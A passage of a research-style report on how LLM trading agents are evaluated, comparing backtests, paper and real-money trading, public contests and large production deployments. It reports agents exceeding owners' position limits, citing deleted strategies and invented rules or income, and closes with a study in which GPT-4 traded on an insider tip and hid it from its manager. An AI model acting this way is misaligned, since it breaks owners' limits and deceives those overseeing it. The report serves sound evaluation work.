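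The tau of 0.21 is close to a worst case. Its interval ran from 0.00 to 0.52 and overlapped slightly with the interval for calm prices. On volatile prices with ten assets, tau was 0.85 for a similar group of policies. Xue also ran the seven simple rules on real prices of eight funds and Bitcoin, and tau stayed between 0.71 and 0.90. Execution assumptions are therefore most likely to determine a ranking when the test is short, the assets are few and the contestants are closely matched, as in many public contests between agents.

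Subtracting a typical cost from each result doesn't correct such a test well, because a policy's own fill rate and slippage explained less than 2% of the variation in how far its rank moved. With language models, different fills also lead to different decisions, because each prompt includes the model's current portfolio. In a group of nine policies, tau was 0.56 when Xue replayed the original decisions with worse fills and 0.44 when the policies made new decisions, though part of that difference may come from random variation in the models' answers.

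### One set of methods in three settings

To learn which fill assumptions are right, researchers have to run the same method in a simulator and on an exchange over the same dates, because synthetic prices can't show this. Yu, Zhou and colleagues ran such a comparison on OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (2026).

The comparison started with 32 methods. Twenty-four were machine-learning models that predict returns from 52 indicators calculated from past prices and volumes. Two used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to trade by trial and error. The other six used language models. DeepSeek, Qwen and FinGPT made fairly direct decisions, while FinMem, FinAgent and TradingAgents added features such as memory or a team of models with different roles. The methods traded from a set of ten large cryptocurrencies and paid OKX's fees in every stage. These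 were 0.10% per trade for coins and 0.05% for perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow a coin's price and let the holder bet on a fall. At 0.10% each way, buying and then selling a coin would have cost 20 basis points in fees, which is the whole edge in the example above.

The researchers chose each method's settings using 2024 data, then backtested the method on 2025 data. They paper traded 14 methods on OKX's simulated exchange from June 4 to September 21, 2026. The four with the highest alpha by August 23 traded real money from August 24 to September 21.

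#### The 2025 backtest and the 2026 paper accounts

In the 2025 backtest, 23 of the 24 machine-learning models made money while Bitcoin lost 7.6%. The best gained 71.7%. The other eight methods all lost money, including the six that used language models, even though any memory of 2025 prices should have helped those six. Qwen lost 68.6%, and DeepSeek lost 43.3% after falling 97% from its peak.

DeepSeek also had the highest alpha, at 278%. Alpha can be high even when an account shrinks, because it depends on average returns. A gain of 100% followed by a loss of 60% averages +20% per period but leaves only 80% of the original money. For a highly leveraged agent, alpha can therefore be badly misleading unless it is reported with the final balance and the drawdown.

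The pattern reversed in paper trading. Six of the eight machine-learning models that advanced lost money, and their median return was -9.8%, compared with 36.0% in the 2025 backtest. All six other methods made money, with a median of 13.2%. Five of those six used language models. (TradingAgents, which had lost the least of the language-model methods in 2025, is missing from the paper-trading results.)

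The backtests were a poor guide to which method to choose, but the reversal is weak evidence that language models had become good traders. Bitcoin rose 30.4% over the same months, and only three of the 14 methods beat it: Qwen, a machine-learning model called LSTM, and the reinforcement-learning method MacroHFT. The test conditions for DeepSeek and Qwen also changed. In the 2025 backtest, both traded only Bitcoin futures, at 10x leverage. In paper trading, they traded several coins at 2x leverage, and the harness limited each position to 15% of the account and all positions together to 60%. Qwen's change from a 68.6% loss to a 37.8% gain therefore reflects a harness that allowed less risk as well as a different market.

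#### Backtest and paper trading over the same dates

To separate the effect of the market from the effect of the simulator, Yu and colleagues also backtested the 14 methods over the paper-trading dates. The two results for each method differed by 6.25 percentage points on average. Ten of the 14 methods did better in paper trading than in the backtest, which was the cruder simulation. FinMem returned -6.6% in the backtest and +5.3% in paper trading. Qwen had the largest gap, returning 11.4% in the backtest, far behind Bitcoin, and 37.8% in paper trading, ahead of Bitcoin.

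Delay did not explain these gaps. The machine-learning models took an average of 18.6 seconds from decision to execution, the three simpler language-model methods took about three minutes, and the two agents with memory took almost nine. But the correlation between a method's delay and the size of its gap was only 0.05. The correlation between the gap and the difference between intended and executed prices was also weak, at -0.15. This is probably because prices can move either way during a delay, sometimes in the agent's favor. With only 14 methods, the comparison could also have missed a moderate relationship.

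Different decisions may explain more of the gap between paper trading and the backtest. For DeepSeek and Qwen, returns were about twice as volatile in paper trading as in the backtest (39% against 21% for Qwen). A few basis points of slippage would not cause that, which suggests that the models held different or larger positions in paper trading. Their prompts include the account's value, its current positions and up to five recent decisions, so small early differences can grow, as in Xue's experiment. The machine-learning models allow a cleaner comparison because they normally produce the same output from the same data. Their average gap was 4.9 points, so data and execution can make a considerable difference even without a language model's variability.

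#### Four weeks with real money

The table shows the returns of the four methods that received real money, along with their backtest and paper-trading results for the same four weeks.

| Method | Backtest | Paper trading | Real-money trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | -2.25% | -0.48% | -0.33% |
| TRA | -9.21% | -10.82% | -14.74% |
| XGBoost | -3.60% | +0.34% | -0.79% |
| Qwen | +6.18% | +10.10% | +3.72% |
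| Holding Bitcoin | +11.63% | +11.63% | +11.63% |

Qwen was the only language model in this stage and the only method to make money on the exchange, but it earned less than a third of what Bitcoin did. If the 60% limit on Qwen's positions still applied, it would explain only part of this gap, because an agent that kept 60% of its account in Bitcoin would have earned about 7%. All four methods had negative alpha with real money, although Qwen's alpha was positive in paper trading over the same dates.

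Three of the four methods did worse with real money than in paper trading. Yu and colleagues conclude that paper trading predicts real results better than backtesting does. Its average error was half that of the backtest for alpha and the Sharpe ratio, but only about 9% lower for returns (2.9 percentage points, compared with 3.2). For Qwen, the backtest missed the real return by 2.5 points, while paper trading missed it by 6.4. The comparison covered only four methods over four weeks, so it is weak evidence that paper trading predicts profit.

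The average difference between the intended and the executed price rose sixfold from paper trading to real-money trading, while the average delay rose only from 39 to 47 seconds. The researchers suggest that worse prices could explain why real returns were lower. This is plausible in general, but it doesn't fit the results for individual methods. With real money, Qwen had the smallest price difference of the four methods but the largest shortfall in return. LSTM had the largest price difference, and its real return was slightly better than its paper return. As before, Qwen's two accounts may have made different trades. Running several identical paper accounts alongside the real one would help settle this, because the spread among the paper accounts would show how much of a 6-point gap is due to chance.

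### The public contests

Public contests are probably the best-known examples of language models trading. Organisers and journalists describe them all as "live", but few clearly involve real orders.

Alpha Arena used real orders, at least in its first season. The startup Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade crypto futures on Hyperliquid, an exchange whose public records let outsiders check every trade. Every two or three minutes, each model received prices, volumes and technical indicators, but no news, and chose its own position sizes and leverage. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, Nof1 gives adverse selection and other execution problems as reasons for not using simulated accounts.

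Nof1 published the details of one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's trades. Claude saw a Bitcoin price of $107,982.50 and decided to buy 0.62 bitcoin, a position worth about $67,000, with an account worth $10,259. The order filled at $108,026. This slippage came to $27, which is 4 basis points of the position but 26 basis points of the account, because the position was 6.5 times as large as the account. The trade made about $1,800 before fees, so the slippage hardly mattered, but an agent with no edge that repeated the trade many times would lose its money quickly.

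The season began on October 18, 2025 and lasted 17 days, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* reports that Qwen3-Max gained $2,232 and DeepSeek $489, while Claude lost $3,081, Grok 4 $4,531, Gemini 2.5 Pro $5,671 and GPT-5 $6,267. Together, the six models lost 28% of their starting money.

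Halfway through the contest, around October 27, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. *Zero alpha* (2025), a blog post, describes a simulation of traders who acted at random on the same coins, with similar leverage and frequency. They did as well as the leading model about 10% of the time. If results are independent, the chance that at least one of six such traders does this well is 47%, so a leader like that would not be surprising even if none of the six contestants had any skill. Nof1 itself warned that early success might be luck and listed the short period and small sample among the season's flaws.

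A later round moved to American technology stocks. Eight models entered four two-week competitions, starting each one with $10,000 per model. ThinkAdvisor (2026), in an article from Bloomberg, reports that they lost about a third of the capital and that only six of the 32 results were profitable. The best result came from Grok 4.20 in the competition where models could see how their rivals were doing. It made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same prompt. The article doesn't make clear how the orders in this round were executed.

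The same doubt applies to Agentic Trader, which the University of Hong Kong's business school began in April 2026. Ten models started with $100,000 each and traded currencies, precious metals and a share index. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes six weeks of "live trading" and models connected to live data, but gives no broker or exchange that executed the orders. It is safest to treat the results as unconfirmed on this point. Qwen gained 9.9% and DeepSeek lost 15.1%. (The announcement names Qwen as the most profitable model in one place and Kimi in another.)

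Whether the fills were real could matter a great deal, because three of the models made more than 1,000 trades each. If each trade was worth half the account, one extra basis point of slippage per trade would have cost about 5% of the account over the six weeks. That is a third of the largest loss, and it could have changed how the middle models ranked.

Agent Market Arena used simulated orders. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes four agent designs that each choose once a day to buy, sell or hold. The daily return is the percentage change in price, with its sign reversed if the agent bet on a fall. The formula has no term for fees, spread or slippage, so an agent could switch from a full bet on a rise to a full bet on a fall every day at no cost. AI Street's *Benchmarking AI Agents in Live Markets* also notes that the project involves no real money or transaction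 costs.

The best Tesla result in the Arena came from a design called InvestorAgent running on GPT-4.1. Over two months, its Sharpe ratio was 6.47, compared with 6.00 for holding the stock. Qian and colleagues present this as the agent outperforming, and its drawdown was also smaller. But the agent earned 40.8% while Tesla rose 46.9%, so holding the stock would have made more money, even before costs.

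LiveTradeBench and AI-Trader also run tests on newly arriving market data, and Yu and colleagues group them with Agent Market Arena as improvements on backtests. In LiveTradeBench, models divide a simulated portfolio among several assets as prices and news come in. AI-Trader's platform offers paper trading, which *What Is AI-Trader?* (2026) recommends for research as much safer than giving agents direct access to real money. This safety is a good reason to start with simulation, and both projects avoid the worst leakage, but neither provides evidence about how real orders are filled.

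Reading only about the winners gives too favourable an impression of these contests. The Flat Circle blog followed 11 of them, according to ThinkAdvisor. At least one model made money in each contest, but the median model was profitable in only two.

The contests may understate what language models could do. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, told Bloomberg that the same agents should perform better inside a top hedge fund, with its private research and better execution. The investor Alexander Izydorczyk wrote that no AI trading bot he follows has shown a lasting edge, but he expects anyone who finds one to keep quiet about it. Both points are reasonable, so the public record cannot rule out that a skilled agent exists, but they give retail customers no reason to think their own agent is skilled.

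### How long a record has to be

Real orders eliminate invented fills, but the average return could still be luck. The usual check is the t-statistic, which is the average return divided by its standard error. A value of about 2 is the conventional threshold for significance.

Suppose an agent's return above the interest rate has an average of m per day and a standard deviation of s. After n days, the standard error of the average is s/√n, so the t-statistic is (m/s) × √n. With N trading days in a year, the annual Sharpe ratio is (m/s) × √N. Combining the two gives a simple rule:

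expected t-statistic ≈ annual Sharpe ratio × √(years of data)

Only a longer record or a better strategy raises the expected t-statistic, which doesn't depend on the number of trading days in a year. Recording the account every minute instead of every day gives more data points but doesn't make the estimate of the average return more precise.

An agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, which would please most fund managers, needs four years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. After four weeks, its expected t-statistic is about 0.28. The table applies the rule to the records described above.

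| Record | Expected t-statistic if the true Sharpe ratio is 1 | True Sharpe ratio needed to expect a t-statistic of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season (17 days) | 0.22 | 9.3 |
| Yu and colleagues, real money (4 weeks) | 0.28 | 7.2 |
| Agentic Trader (6 weeks) | 0.34 | 5.9 |
| Agent Market Arena (2 months) | 0.41 | 4.9 |
| One year | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Four years | 2.0 | 1.0 |

If returns follow a normal distribution, an agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 will beat the interest rate over four weeks about 61% of the time, while an agent with no skill will do so 50% of the time. A profitable month is therefore only weak evidence that an agent has skill.

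Four years is also optimistic. An expected t-statistic of 2 gives the agent only about an even chance of passing the threshold. It needs almost eight years for an 80% chance. The rule also assumes that returns are independent and not too extreme, but leveraged crypto accounts tend to have rare, very large losses that a short record may miss. When several agents compete, the winner needs a t-statistic higher than 2, because one of them would come first even if none had any skill.

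The Tesla result in Agent Market Arena has a Sharpe ratio of 6.47 over two months, which gives a t-statistic of about 2.6. That looks significant, but holding Tesla gives about 2.4, and both are high mainly because Tesla went up. Testing for skill requires applying the rule to alpha, which is usually much smaller relative to its variability. The earlier estimate of 52 years was calculated this way. An alpha of 2% a year, with a standard error of 7.2 points for about a year of data, gives a ratio of 0.28, and (2/0.28)² is roughly 52.

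Evaluators can avoid this problem by scoring something with more independent outcomes than an account balance. The investment firm Intelligent Alpha tests whether models can predict the direction of companies' earnings estimates, and ThinkAdvisor reports that ChatGPT was right 68% of the time in the fourth quarter of 2025. A few hundred companies can provide a few hundred outcomes in one quarter, though these are not fully independent. However, a correct earnings forecast doesn't guarantee a profitable trade, since the market may have expected the same thing.

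A short real-money trial can still measure execution well. In the earlier example, a trade made 9 basis points on paper but had 12 basis points of slippage. If the results of such trades before slippage have a standard deviation of 200 basis points, it would take almost 2,000 trades to show with a t-statistic of 2 that the 9 basis point profit is real. But if slippage has a standard deviation of 10 basis points, 100 trades would be enough to estimate its average to within about 2 basis points and to show that it is larger than the simulated profit. A few weeks of small real orders can therefore be enough to reject an agent, even though they are far too few to show that it has skill. Passing such a trial in a quiet month is less reassuring, because in a crash spreads widen, offers disappear from the order book, and slippage can be many times higher.

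## What thousands of agents did with users' accounts

DX Research Group (DXRG), a company that ran two trading systems in 2026 and analysed the results itself, produced the largest record of what happens when thousands of owners each set up their own agent. Contests between six or ten agents can't show this. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) found no sign of skill in either system. They also concluded that the harness, which they call the operating layer, determined the agents' behaviour more than the owners' written strategies or the model's own reasoning did.

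### Two systems from one operator

The first system, DX Terminal Pro, ran for 21 days from February 26, 2026. Users put real ether into 3,505 accounts, and an agent in each account traded 12 memecoins, which are crypto tokens with no business behind them. All the agents used the same model, Qwen3-235B, and about every five minutes each had to buy, sell or do nothing. Owners could write a strategy, set five sliders from 1 to 5 (trading activity, risk, trade size, holding style and diversification), pause the agent, or withdraw unspent ether. They could not choose individual trades. DXRG (2026) told them in its launch announcement that strategy was "the only edge", since everyone had the same model.

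Each trade cost 2.3% in fees, so a token had to rise almost 5% between purchase and sale for an agent to break even. Only 16.2% of accounts finished with a profit, and the median account ended with about 49% of the money put in. Yet owners withdrew 92% of all the ether they had deposited, perhaps because larger accounts lost less or because owners took out money that their agents had never traded.

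*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same team, describes how the system confined the agents. The software acting for an agent could swap tokens, but it could not withdraw money or change the owner's settings, and it rejected any trade above the owner's maximum size. Of the orders that passed these checks, 99.9% went through. This figure measures only whether trades were technically sound, so an agent whose trades all went through could still have lost its owner money.

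The second system, DXAP, ran on Hyperliquid, the exchange that Alpha Arena used. Between June 8 and August 15, users created 500 to 599 agents, depending on the count, with about 100 active at a time. The agents traded about 100 perpetual futures with leverage, and most ran at set intervals of 15 minutes to four hours. Most had accounts with $10,000 in simulated money. Six of 19 users traded real money, in positions of $14 to $2,000. If those 19 were all the users, very few people owned these hundreds of agents.

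The paper's subtitle describes a six-month record, but agents traded on only 90 of those days. DXRG also has an interest in the conclusion, because it builds harnesses and is training its own trading model. The team does report that its agents lost money and lists three earlier findings it had to retract, which counts in its favor.

### Losses on paper and a comparison with people

The DXAP agents lost $217,000 between June 8 and July 26, most of it pretend money, at a uniform fee of 5.5 basis points per order. They would have lost $148,000 without fees.

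The paper accounts were more forgiving than the exchange because they left out slippage and funding. Funding is an hourly payment between traders betting on a rise and traders betting on a fall, which keeps the price of a perpetual future close to that of its coin. Leaving it out probably made little difference for most positions. At the base rate in Hyperliquid's *Funding*, a trader betting on a rise pays 0.00125% an hour, so a position held for two hours, about the median for these agents, would have cost 0.0025%. However, the rate can reach 4% an hour when demand is very one-sided.

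The third difference is that paper positions were liquidated too late. According to Hyperliquid's *Liquidations*, the exchange requires a trader's remaining money to be at least 1.25% to 16.7% of the position's value, depending on the asset, while the paper accounts required 0.4% for every asset. Barton and colleagues estimate that this made liquidation roughly twice as late, but the delay depends on the asset. With leverage of 5, a paper position betting on a rise was liquidated after the price fell 19.7%. The exchange would liquidate the same position after a fall of 19.0% in an asset that allows leverage of up to 40, but after a fall of 11.1% in one that allows no more than 5.

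All three differences probably made the paper-trading results look better than real trading would have, so they don't weaken the finding that the agents lost money. Barton and colleagues also pooled the paper and real accounts in their analysis. They flag the real trades, but their main results do not show whether agents traded differently with real money.

The comparison with human traders is much weaker. Agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, against 50% for people on the same exchange. These figures cover four days in August and 353 agent trades. Treating those trades as independent gives a 95% interval of about 5 points either side of 41%, but positions opened on the same day are affected by the same market moves. According to the team's own guidelines, ignoring this makes intervals about 2.5 times too narrow. The corrected interval is about 13 points either side, which includes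 50%. The agents also bet on a rise in about 78% of their trades and the people in about 60%, so a few days of falling prices could have produced the gap. The human traders were sampled from the exchange's leaderboard, which may over-represent successful traders.

### Half the accounts in one token

In DX Terminal Pro, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought a token called FEET within a single hour on March 1. At the peak, agents were making 441 purchases a minute. They could not communicate, but they all read the same market data, and each purchase raised the price and trading volume that the others saw at their next turn. There were also 3,878 occasions when at least ten accounts sold the same token within ten minutes. In the largest, agents sold a token called POOPCOIN 438 times, with a median of 9.5 seconds between sales.

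People also rush into rising tokens. Barton and colleagues don't isolate a cause, but they suspect that the shared model, prompt and data amplified this behaviour in the agents. They argue that the agents were still diverse, because 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents were both buying and selling the same token. That standard is easy to meet. If most of the roughly 300,000 recorded actions were trades, each such period had on average at least four trades per token, and four trades decided by coin flips would include both a purchase and a sale 87.5% of the time.

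The evidence that the agents grew more alike is also doubtful. When accounts were compared in pairs, the tokens held by both rose from an average of 30% to 47% of the tokens held by either. But the contest periodically eliminated the token with the lowest market value, and with fewer tokens to choose from, portfolios would have overlapped more even if the agents had chosen at random.

### Leverage that ignored risk

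DXAP's agents chose their own leverage, and the risk slider influenced it. Each step up the slider went with an increase of 0.425, so the difference between the lowest and highest settings was about 1.7. Market conditions had almost no influence. Barton and colleagues divided 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how much the asset's price had varied over the previous 24 hours:

| Group | Hourly volatility (basis points) | Median leverage | Median position | Share liquidated | Median return (basis points) |
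|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 30.8 | 5.0 | $3,500 | 0.7% | -10.6 |
| 2 | 49.2 | 5.0 | $4,000 | 2.2% | -34.3 |
| 3 | 70.3 | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.6% | -44.5 |
| 4 | 93.9 | 5.0 | $5,140 | 3.9% | -49.0 |
| 5 | 121.8 | 5.0 | $5,405 | 3.6% | -54.9 |
| Most volatile | 175.2 | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.3% | -98.2 |

If hourly price changes are independent, a typical daily move is about 1.5% in the calmest group of assets and 8.6% in the most volatile. With leverage of 5, a trader would gain or lose about 7.5% of their own money on a typical day in the calmest group and about 43% in the most volatile. To take the same risk in both, an agent that used leverage of 5 in the calmest group would have had to use about 0.9 in the most volatile. Instead, the agents took somewhat larger positions in the more volatile assets.

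The team attributes the worsening returns to position size, because the results of a standard exit rule hardly differed between the groups. This suggests that the agents timed their purchases no worse in volatile assets, but it is as consistent with the agents selling at worse times as it is with position size.

Only 205 positions (3.2%) ended in liquidation, but they accounted for 74% of all the money lost on losing trades. Of the 205 liquidations, 128 (62%) came from a single combination of settings: a momentum strategy, which buys what has been rising, with the trading-frequency slider at 5. That combination made up about 11% of positions, so roughly 18% of its positions were liquidated, compared with little more than 1% of the rest. None of the 411 momentum positions at lower frequency settings were liquidated.

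Barton and colleagues conclude that owners chose this risk when they set up their agents. The pattern is strong and spans 70 agents. But owners picked their own settings, and those who wanted constant momentum trading may also have written more aggressive instructions. Turning the slider down might therefore have prevented fewer liquidations than the figures suggest.

### Nine assets on a list

The harness showed each DXAP agent a list of "movers": the three assets that had gained the most, the three that had lost the most and the three with the highest trading volume. Agents could trade about 100 assets, but 46.5% of the positions they opened were in assets on this list, compared with 8.9% if they had chosen at random.

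Some of that could reflect the assets rather than the list, since a trader may have good reasons to look at assets whose prices are moving. To separate the two, the researchers compared assets just above and just below the list's cutoff. The third- and fourth-largest gainers are usually very similar, but only the third appeared on the list of top gainers. Agents opened 290 positions in third-ranked assets and 160 in fourth-ranked ones. After adjusting for the general decline in interest with rank, the researchers found that being on the list made an asset 1.75 times as likely to be chosen (interval 1.49 to 2.06). This is the best causal evidence from either system while it was running, because no owner or agent decided which side of the cutoff an asset fell on.

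The list did not lead the agents to good trades. The agents favoured assets that had risen more than 0.75% in the past hour, opening positions in them about 2.5 times as often as their share of the available opportunities would predict. These positions gained nothing on average over the next four hours. The agents also chose poorly among these assets, and their picks did about 8 basis points worse over an hour than random picks would have. The list steered a large share of the trading, although whoever designs such a display may regard it as neutral information.

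### When the slider and the strategy disagree

An owner might set trading activity to its minimum but write a strategy that calls for constant trading. Barton and colleagues report that agents in DXAP often followed the text in such cases and traded far more than the frequency slider called for, while in DX Terminal Pro the slider took precedence. Among agents at the lowest activity setting, those whose text insistently told them to trade did so on 3.95% of their turns, compared with 1.51% for the others.

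Insistent text increased trading 2.6 times in DX Terminal Pro, so it is a stretch to say that the slider overrode the text. The slider did keep these agents far below the 16.8% of turns on which agents at the highest setting traded. This result is odd because the prompt, which the team published in its April paper, ranked high- and medium-priority strategies above the sliders and only low-priority suggestions below them. If the sliders did prevail, the model was not following that order of priority.

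The leverage data also suggest that written instructions matter more than the paper's main conclusion implies. When DXAP owners named a leverage in their text, the agents followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Lasting differences between agents explained 60% of the variation in leverage, but those differences include the owners' written strategies as well as their slider settings.

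Owners who gave specific instructions had better results in DX Terminal Pro. According to the April paper, owners who specified exit conditions or changes to settings made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who just asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. The September paper gives the same figure but compares these owners with the median, so the figure needs some caution. Of the 87 owners who used only the sliders and the strategy form, not the chat, 41% made a profit. The instructions were not randomly assigned, and owners who write precise rules may also be more experienced traders.

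### A warning that failed and an exit that helped

DXRG's prompts required agents to calculate and state the liquidation distance, which is how far the price could move against them before the exchange closed the position. Agents did so on only 45% of the turns when they opened a position, and they chose the same sizes whether or not they did. Positions with a stated distance ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, against 1.2% for the others. The calculation probably didn't cause the extra liquidations. The researchers suspect that agents tended to state the distance when they were already taking an aggressive position.

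The remedy that worked was a bracket, a pair of orders that bypasses the model's judgement by automatically closing a position at a set loss or gain. The team tested one with a stop at 2% and a target at 4%, so an agent that bought at $100 would sell at $98 or $104, whichever came first. Compared with the agents' actual exits from the same positions, the bracket improved the result by 39.0 basis points per position, with an interval from 21.3 to 56.5. About 60% of the improvement came from the 205 positions that had ended in liquidation. Without those positions, the improvement was still 16.6 basis points.

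None of the 16 exit rules that the team tried made the agents profitable. A stop limits the loss on a bad position, but it can't make entries with no edge profitable. For example, an agent might buy at $100 and sell when the price reaches either $104 or $98. If the price is equally likely to move up or down at each step, it reaches $104 first one time in three. The average result is then (1/3 × $4) − (2/3 × $2) = 0, before fees of 11 basis points for the purchase and sale. The best of the 16 rules lost 9.5 basis points per position, which is about what a trader with no skill would lose to fees alone.

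The 39 basis points are also an estimate from past prices. In a calculation, the stop can fill at exactly $98, but on the exchange a fast-falling price may jump from $98.50 to $97 with no buyers in between. On the other hand, real positions in many assets would have been liquidated sooner, which would make a stop more valuable.

Barton and colleagues also argue that the agents gave up large gains. They found that 43.2% of positions were up at least 3% at some point within 24 hours of opening, yet 49.3% of those closed at a loss. This comparison makes the agents look worse than they were, because the best price within a day is known only afterwards. The agents also typically held a position for about two hours, so some of the gains may have come after they had sold.

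In one 48-hour period, the DXAP harness opened 35 positions but failed to attach a protective order to 24 of them because it hit a quota error and did not retry. The team proposes fixing this with a single operation that opens a position only if it can also attach the protective order. Such failures are easy to miss because a connection can report success even when a tool call fails, as happened with 14.9% of calls in another of the team's tests.

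The team also tried screening orders after the model had written them. They ran each order, along with the information the agent had seen, through a small separate model and applied a statistical test to that model's internal activity to predict liquidation. The test flagged 10% of orders and caught 71 of the 205 liquidations, compared with 57 for a test based on ordinary data. Eight of every nine flagged orders did not end in liquidation, so blocking them all would have stopped many harmless trades. The researchers call this result provisional.

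### Deleted instructions and invented income

DXAP's agents could write notes to a memory file and read them on later turns. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted, and was still citing the deleted text three weeks later. Other agents recorded income from funding payments, although the paper accounts never paid any.

Agents also kept their memory files badly. Two thirds of the 77,269 memory operations were meant to shorten a file, but 40% of those made it longer. Agents that wrote to memory more frequently tended to have worse results, with a correlation of -0.20. Bad notes may have led to bad trades, or agents that were already doing badly may have written more notes.

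Before DX Terminal Pro launched, Barton and colleagues found a related fault. In tests, 57% of decisions to sell cited a rule the model had made up, such as "Rule A". The agent then read its earlier decision and treated the rule as established. The team removed legal-sounding language from the prompt, told the model that past decisions were not precedents and prohibited invented rules. The share then fell to 3%. The improvement did not fully carry over to trading with real money. Over the three weeks, the share of trades with fabricated reasons fell from 13.3% to 6.1%, but the share of decisions to do nothing that had fabricated reasons stayed between 41% and 54%. The tests and the live trading may not have used the same measure, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

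### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Comparing the influence of the harness with that of the model requires varying both, and DXRG's two systems hardly varied the model. DX Terminal Pro used only one model, and 86 of DXAP's 91 active agents used qwen3.7-plus on the July day when the team counted. The records can therefore show that sliders and lists influenced agents running on a particular model, but not that they had more influence than a change of model would have had.

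The best evidence for the harness's influence comes from experiments the team ran before launching DX Terminal Pro, changing the prompt but keeping the same model. Moving the sentence about the 2.3% fee from the eighth paragraph to the first raised the share of reasoning that mentioned fees from 3% to 74%. In another version, the team set minimum rates at which agents should do nothing, and agents at the highest activity setting traded less than those in the middle.

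Some agents also sold a token called DOGPANTS as its elimination approached, although holders were due compensation. When the prompt explained the compensation before showing the price crash, the share of money that agents invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0%.

To test how much the choice of model matters, Barton and colleagues replayed 416 situations recorded over seven days and asked three leading models what to do in each. They scored each answer by regret, the difference between its result and the best result possible with hindsight. The models' average regret ranged from 263.3 to 264.4 basis points, and no difference was close to statistically significant. The team infers that switching to a different off-the-shelf model brings no measurable gain.

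This tie is weaker evidence than it looks. When the models had to pick a trade, all three did about as well as chance, with choices ranking around the 50th percentile of the options. Models with no skill at a task will tie whether or not the harness matters. The replay also used the same harness throughout, so it could not show the effect of changing it, and seven days provide few independent tests of a market decision.

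The models also differed greatly in how consistently they traded. When the researchers asked the same question three times, Claude Fable 5 changed the asset or the direction of its trade in 35% of situations, while two Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%. Neither pattern earned more, and the test cost $8.25 to run with qwen3.7-plus, against $203.61 with Claude. But an owner who wants to predict what an agent will do has a reason to care which model it runs on.

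Upgrading the model and the harness both improved results in the team's test of whether a model could put together a valid crypto swap. A newer Claude model raised the success rate from 87% to 96%, and an improved harness eliminated almost all the remaining failures, raising it to 99.9%.

Tests by other researchers give mixed evidence on how much the choice of model matters. Qian and colleagues concluded from Agent Market Arena that the agent's design affected results more than the model did. Yet in one of their four designs, the return on Tesla was 40.8% with GPT-4.1 and 10.6% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. In a contest run by HKU Business School, where only the model varied, results were about 25 percentage points apart. Some of that gap may be luck, since Wang's repeat runs of a single model also produced different results.

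Outside trading, how much the harness (the software around the model) affects results depends on the task. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that a newer model raised one coding harness's score from 49.0% to 73.2%, while GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the harness. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, three harnesses differed modestly in output quality but substantially in speed and cost.

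*Herculean* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the kind of study the question requires. It tested five agent designs on six models, or 30 combinations, in four kinds of financial work, including simulated trading of four American stocks. No model had a single design that was best for all four kinds of work, and doing well at one was a weak predictor of doing well at the others. On an auditing task, the accuracy of one DeepSeek model ranged from 16% to 47% depending on the agent design. Peng and Qian each worked on both this study and Agent Market Arena, so the two are not fully independent. But *Herculean* attributes results to the combination of design and task rather than to the model alone. An owner who switches models, or a broker that adds a list of the day's biggest gainers to an agent's data, may therefore change the agent's behaviour in ways that its earlier record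 doesn't predict.

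## Whether good conduct in a test predicts conduct with real money

A trading agent's conduct covers whether it keeps to its owner's limits and the market's rules, and whether it truthfully reports what it did. Conduct is separate from returns, since an agent can make or lose money whether or not it obeys the rules.

An agent's return is a poor guide to whether it keeps within its trading limits. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ran five models on paper accounts for 30 days from April 13, 2026, with hard limits on leverage, the share of the account in one asset, and similar risks. An automatic checker compared each decision with the limits. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 earned almost the same return (5.77% and 5.74%), but their pass rates were 87.7% and 68.2%. Across the five models, the rank correlation between return and pass rate was about -0.1, so the more profitable agents were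 not noticeably more or less likely to keep within the limits.

Hygentra AI, which sells trading agents, found a similar mismatch among four of its own. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent with the highest average return per trade exceeded its limit of five open positions for 28 days, at one point holding seven. The only agent with a negative average return never exceeded the limit.

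Testers therefore have to measure conduct directly, and they usually do so in a simulation. The argument for relying on the result goes like this:

1. The test gave the agent the temptations it will meet in the market.
2. The agent behaved as it would have outside a test.
3. The test included enough cases to reveal rare acts.
4. Therefore, an agent that obeyed the rules in the test will obey them in the market.

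### An inside tip and a report to the manager

An agent with no opportunity to break a rule will have a clean record. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave two Claude models a large order to buy in a simulated market, and neither triggered a conduct alert. When the same models had to offer to buy and sell at the same time, both sometimes accidentally traded with themselves, a problem the buying task alone would not have revealed.

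In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn built the best-known test with a deliberate temptation. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, GPT-4 played an investment manager at a fictional firm. While under pressure to perform, it received a tip about a merger that was not yet public. GPT-4 traded on the tip and then avoided disclosing it when reporting to its manager, although nothing in the prompt told it to lie. Varying the instructions from permissive or profit-oriented to strongly discouraging such trades substantially changed how likely GPT-4 was to make the trade.

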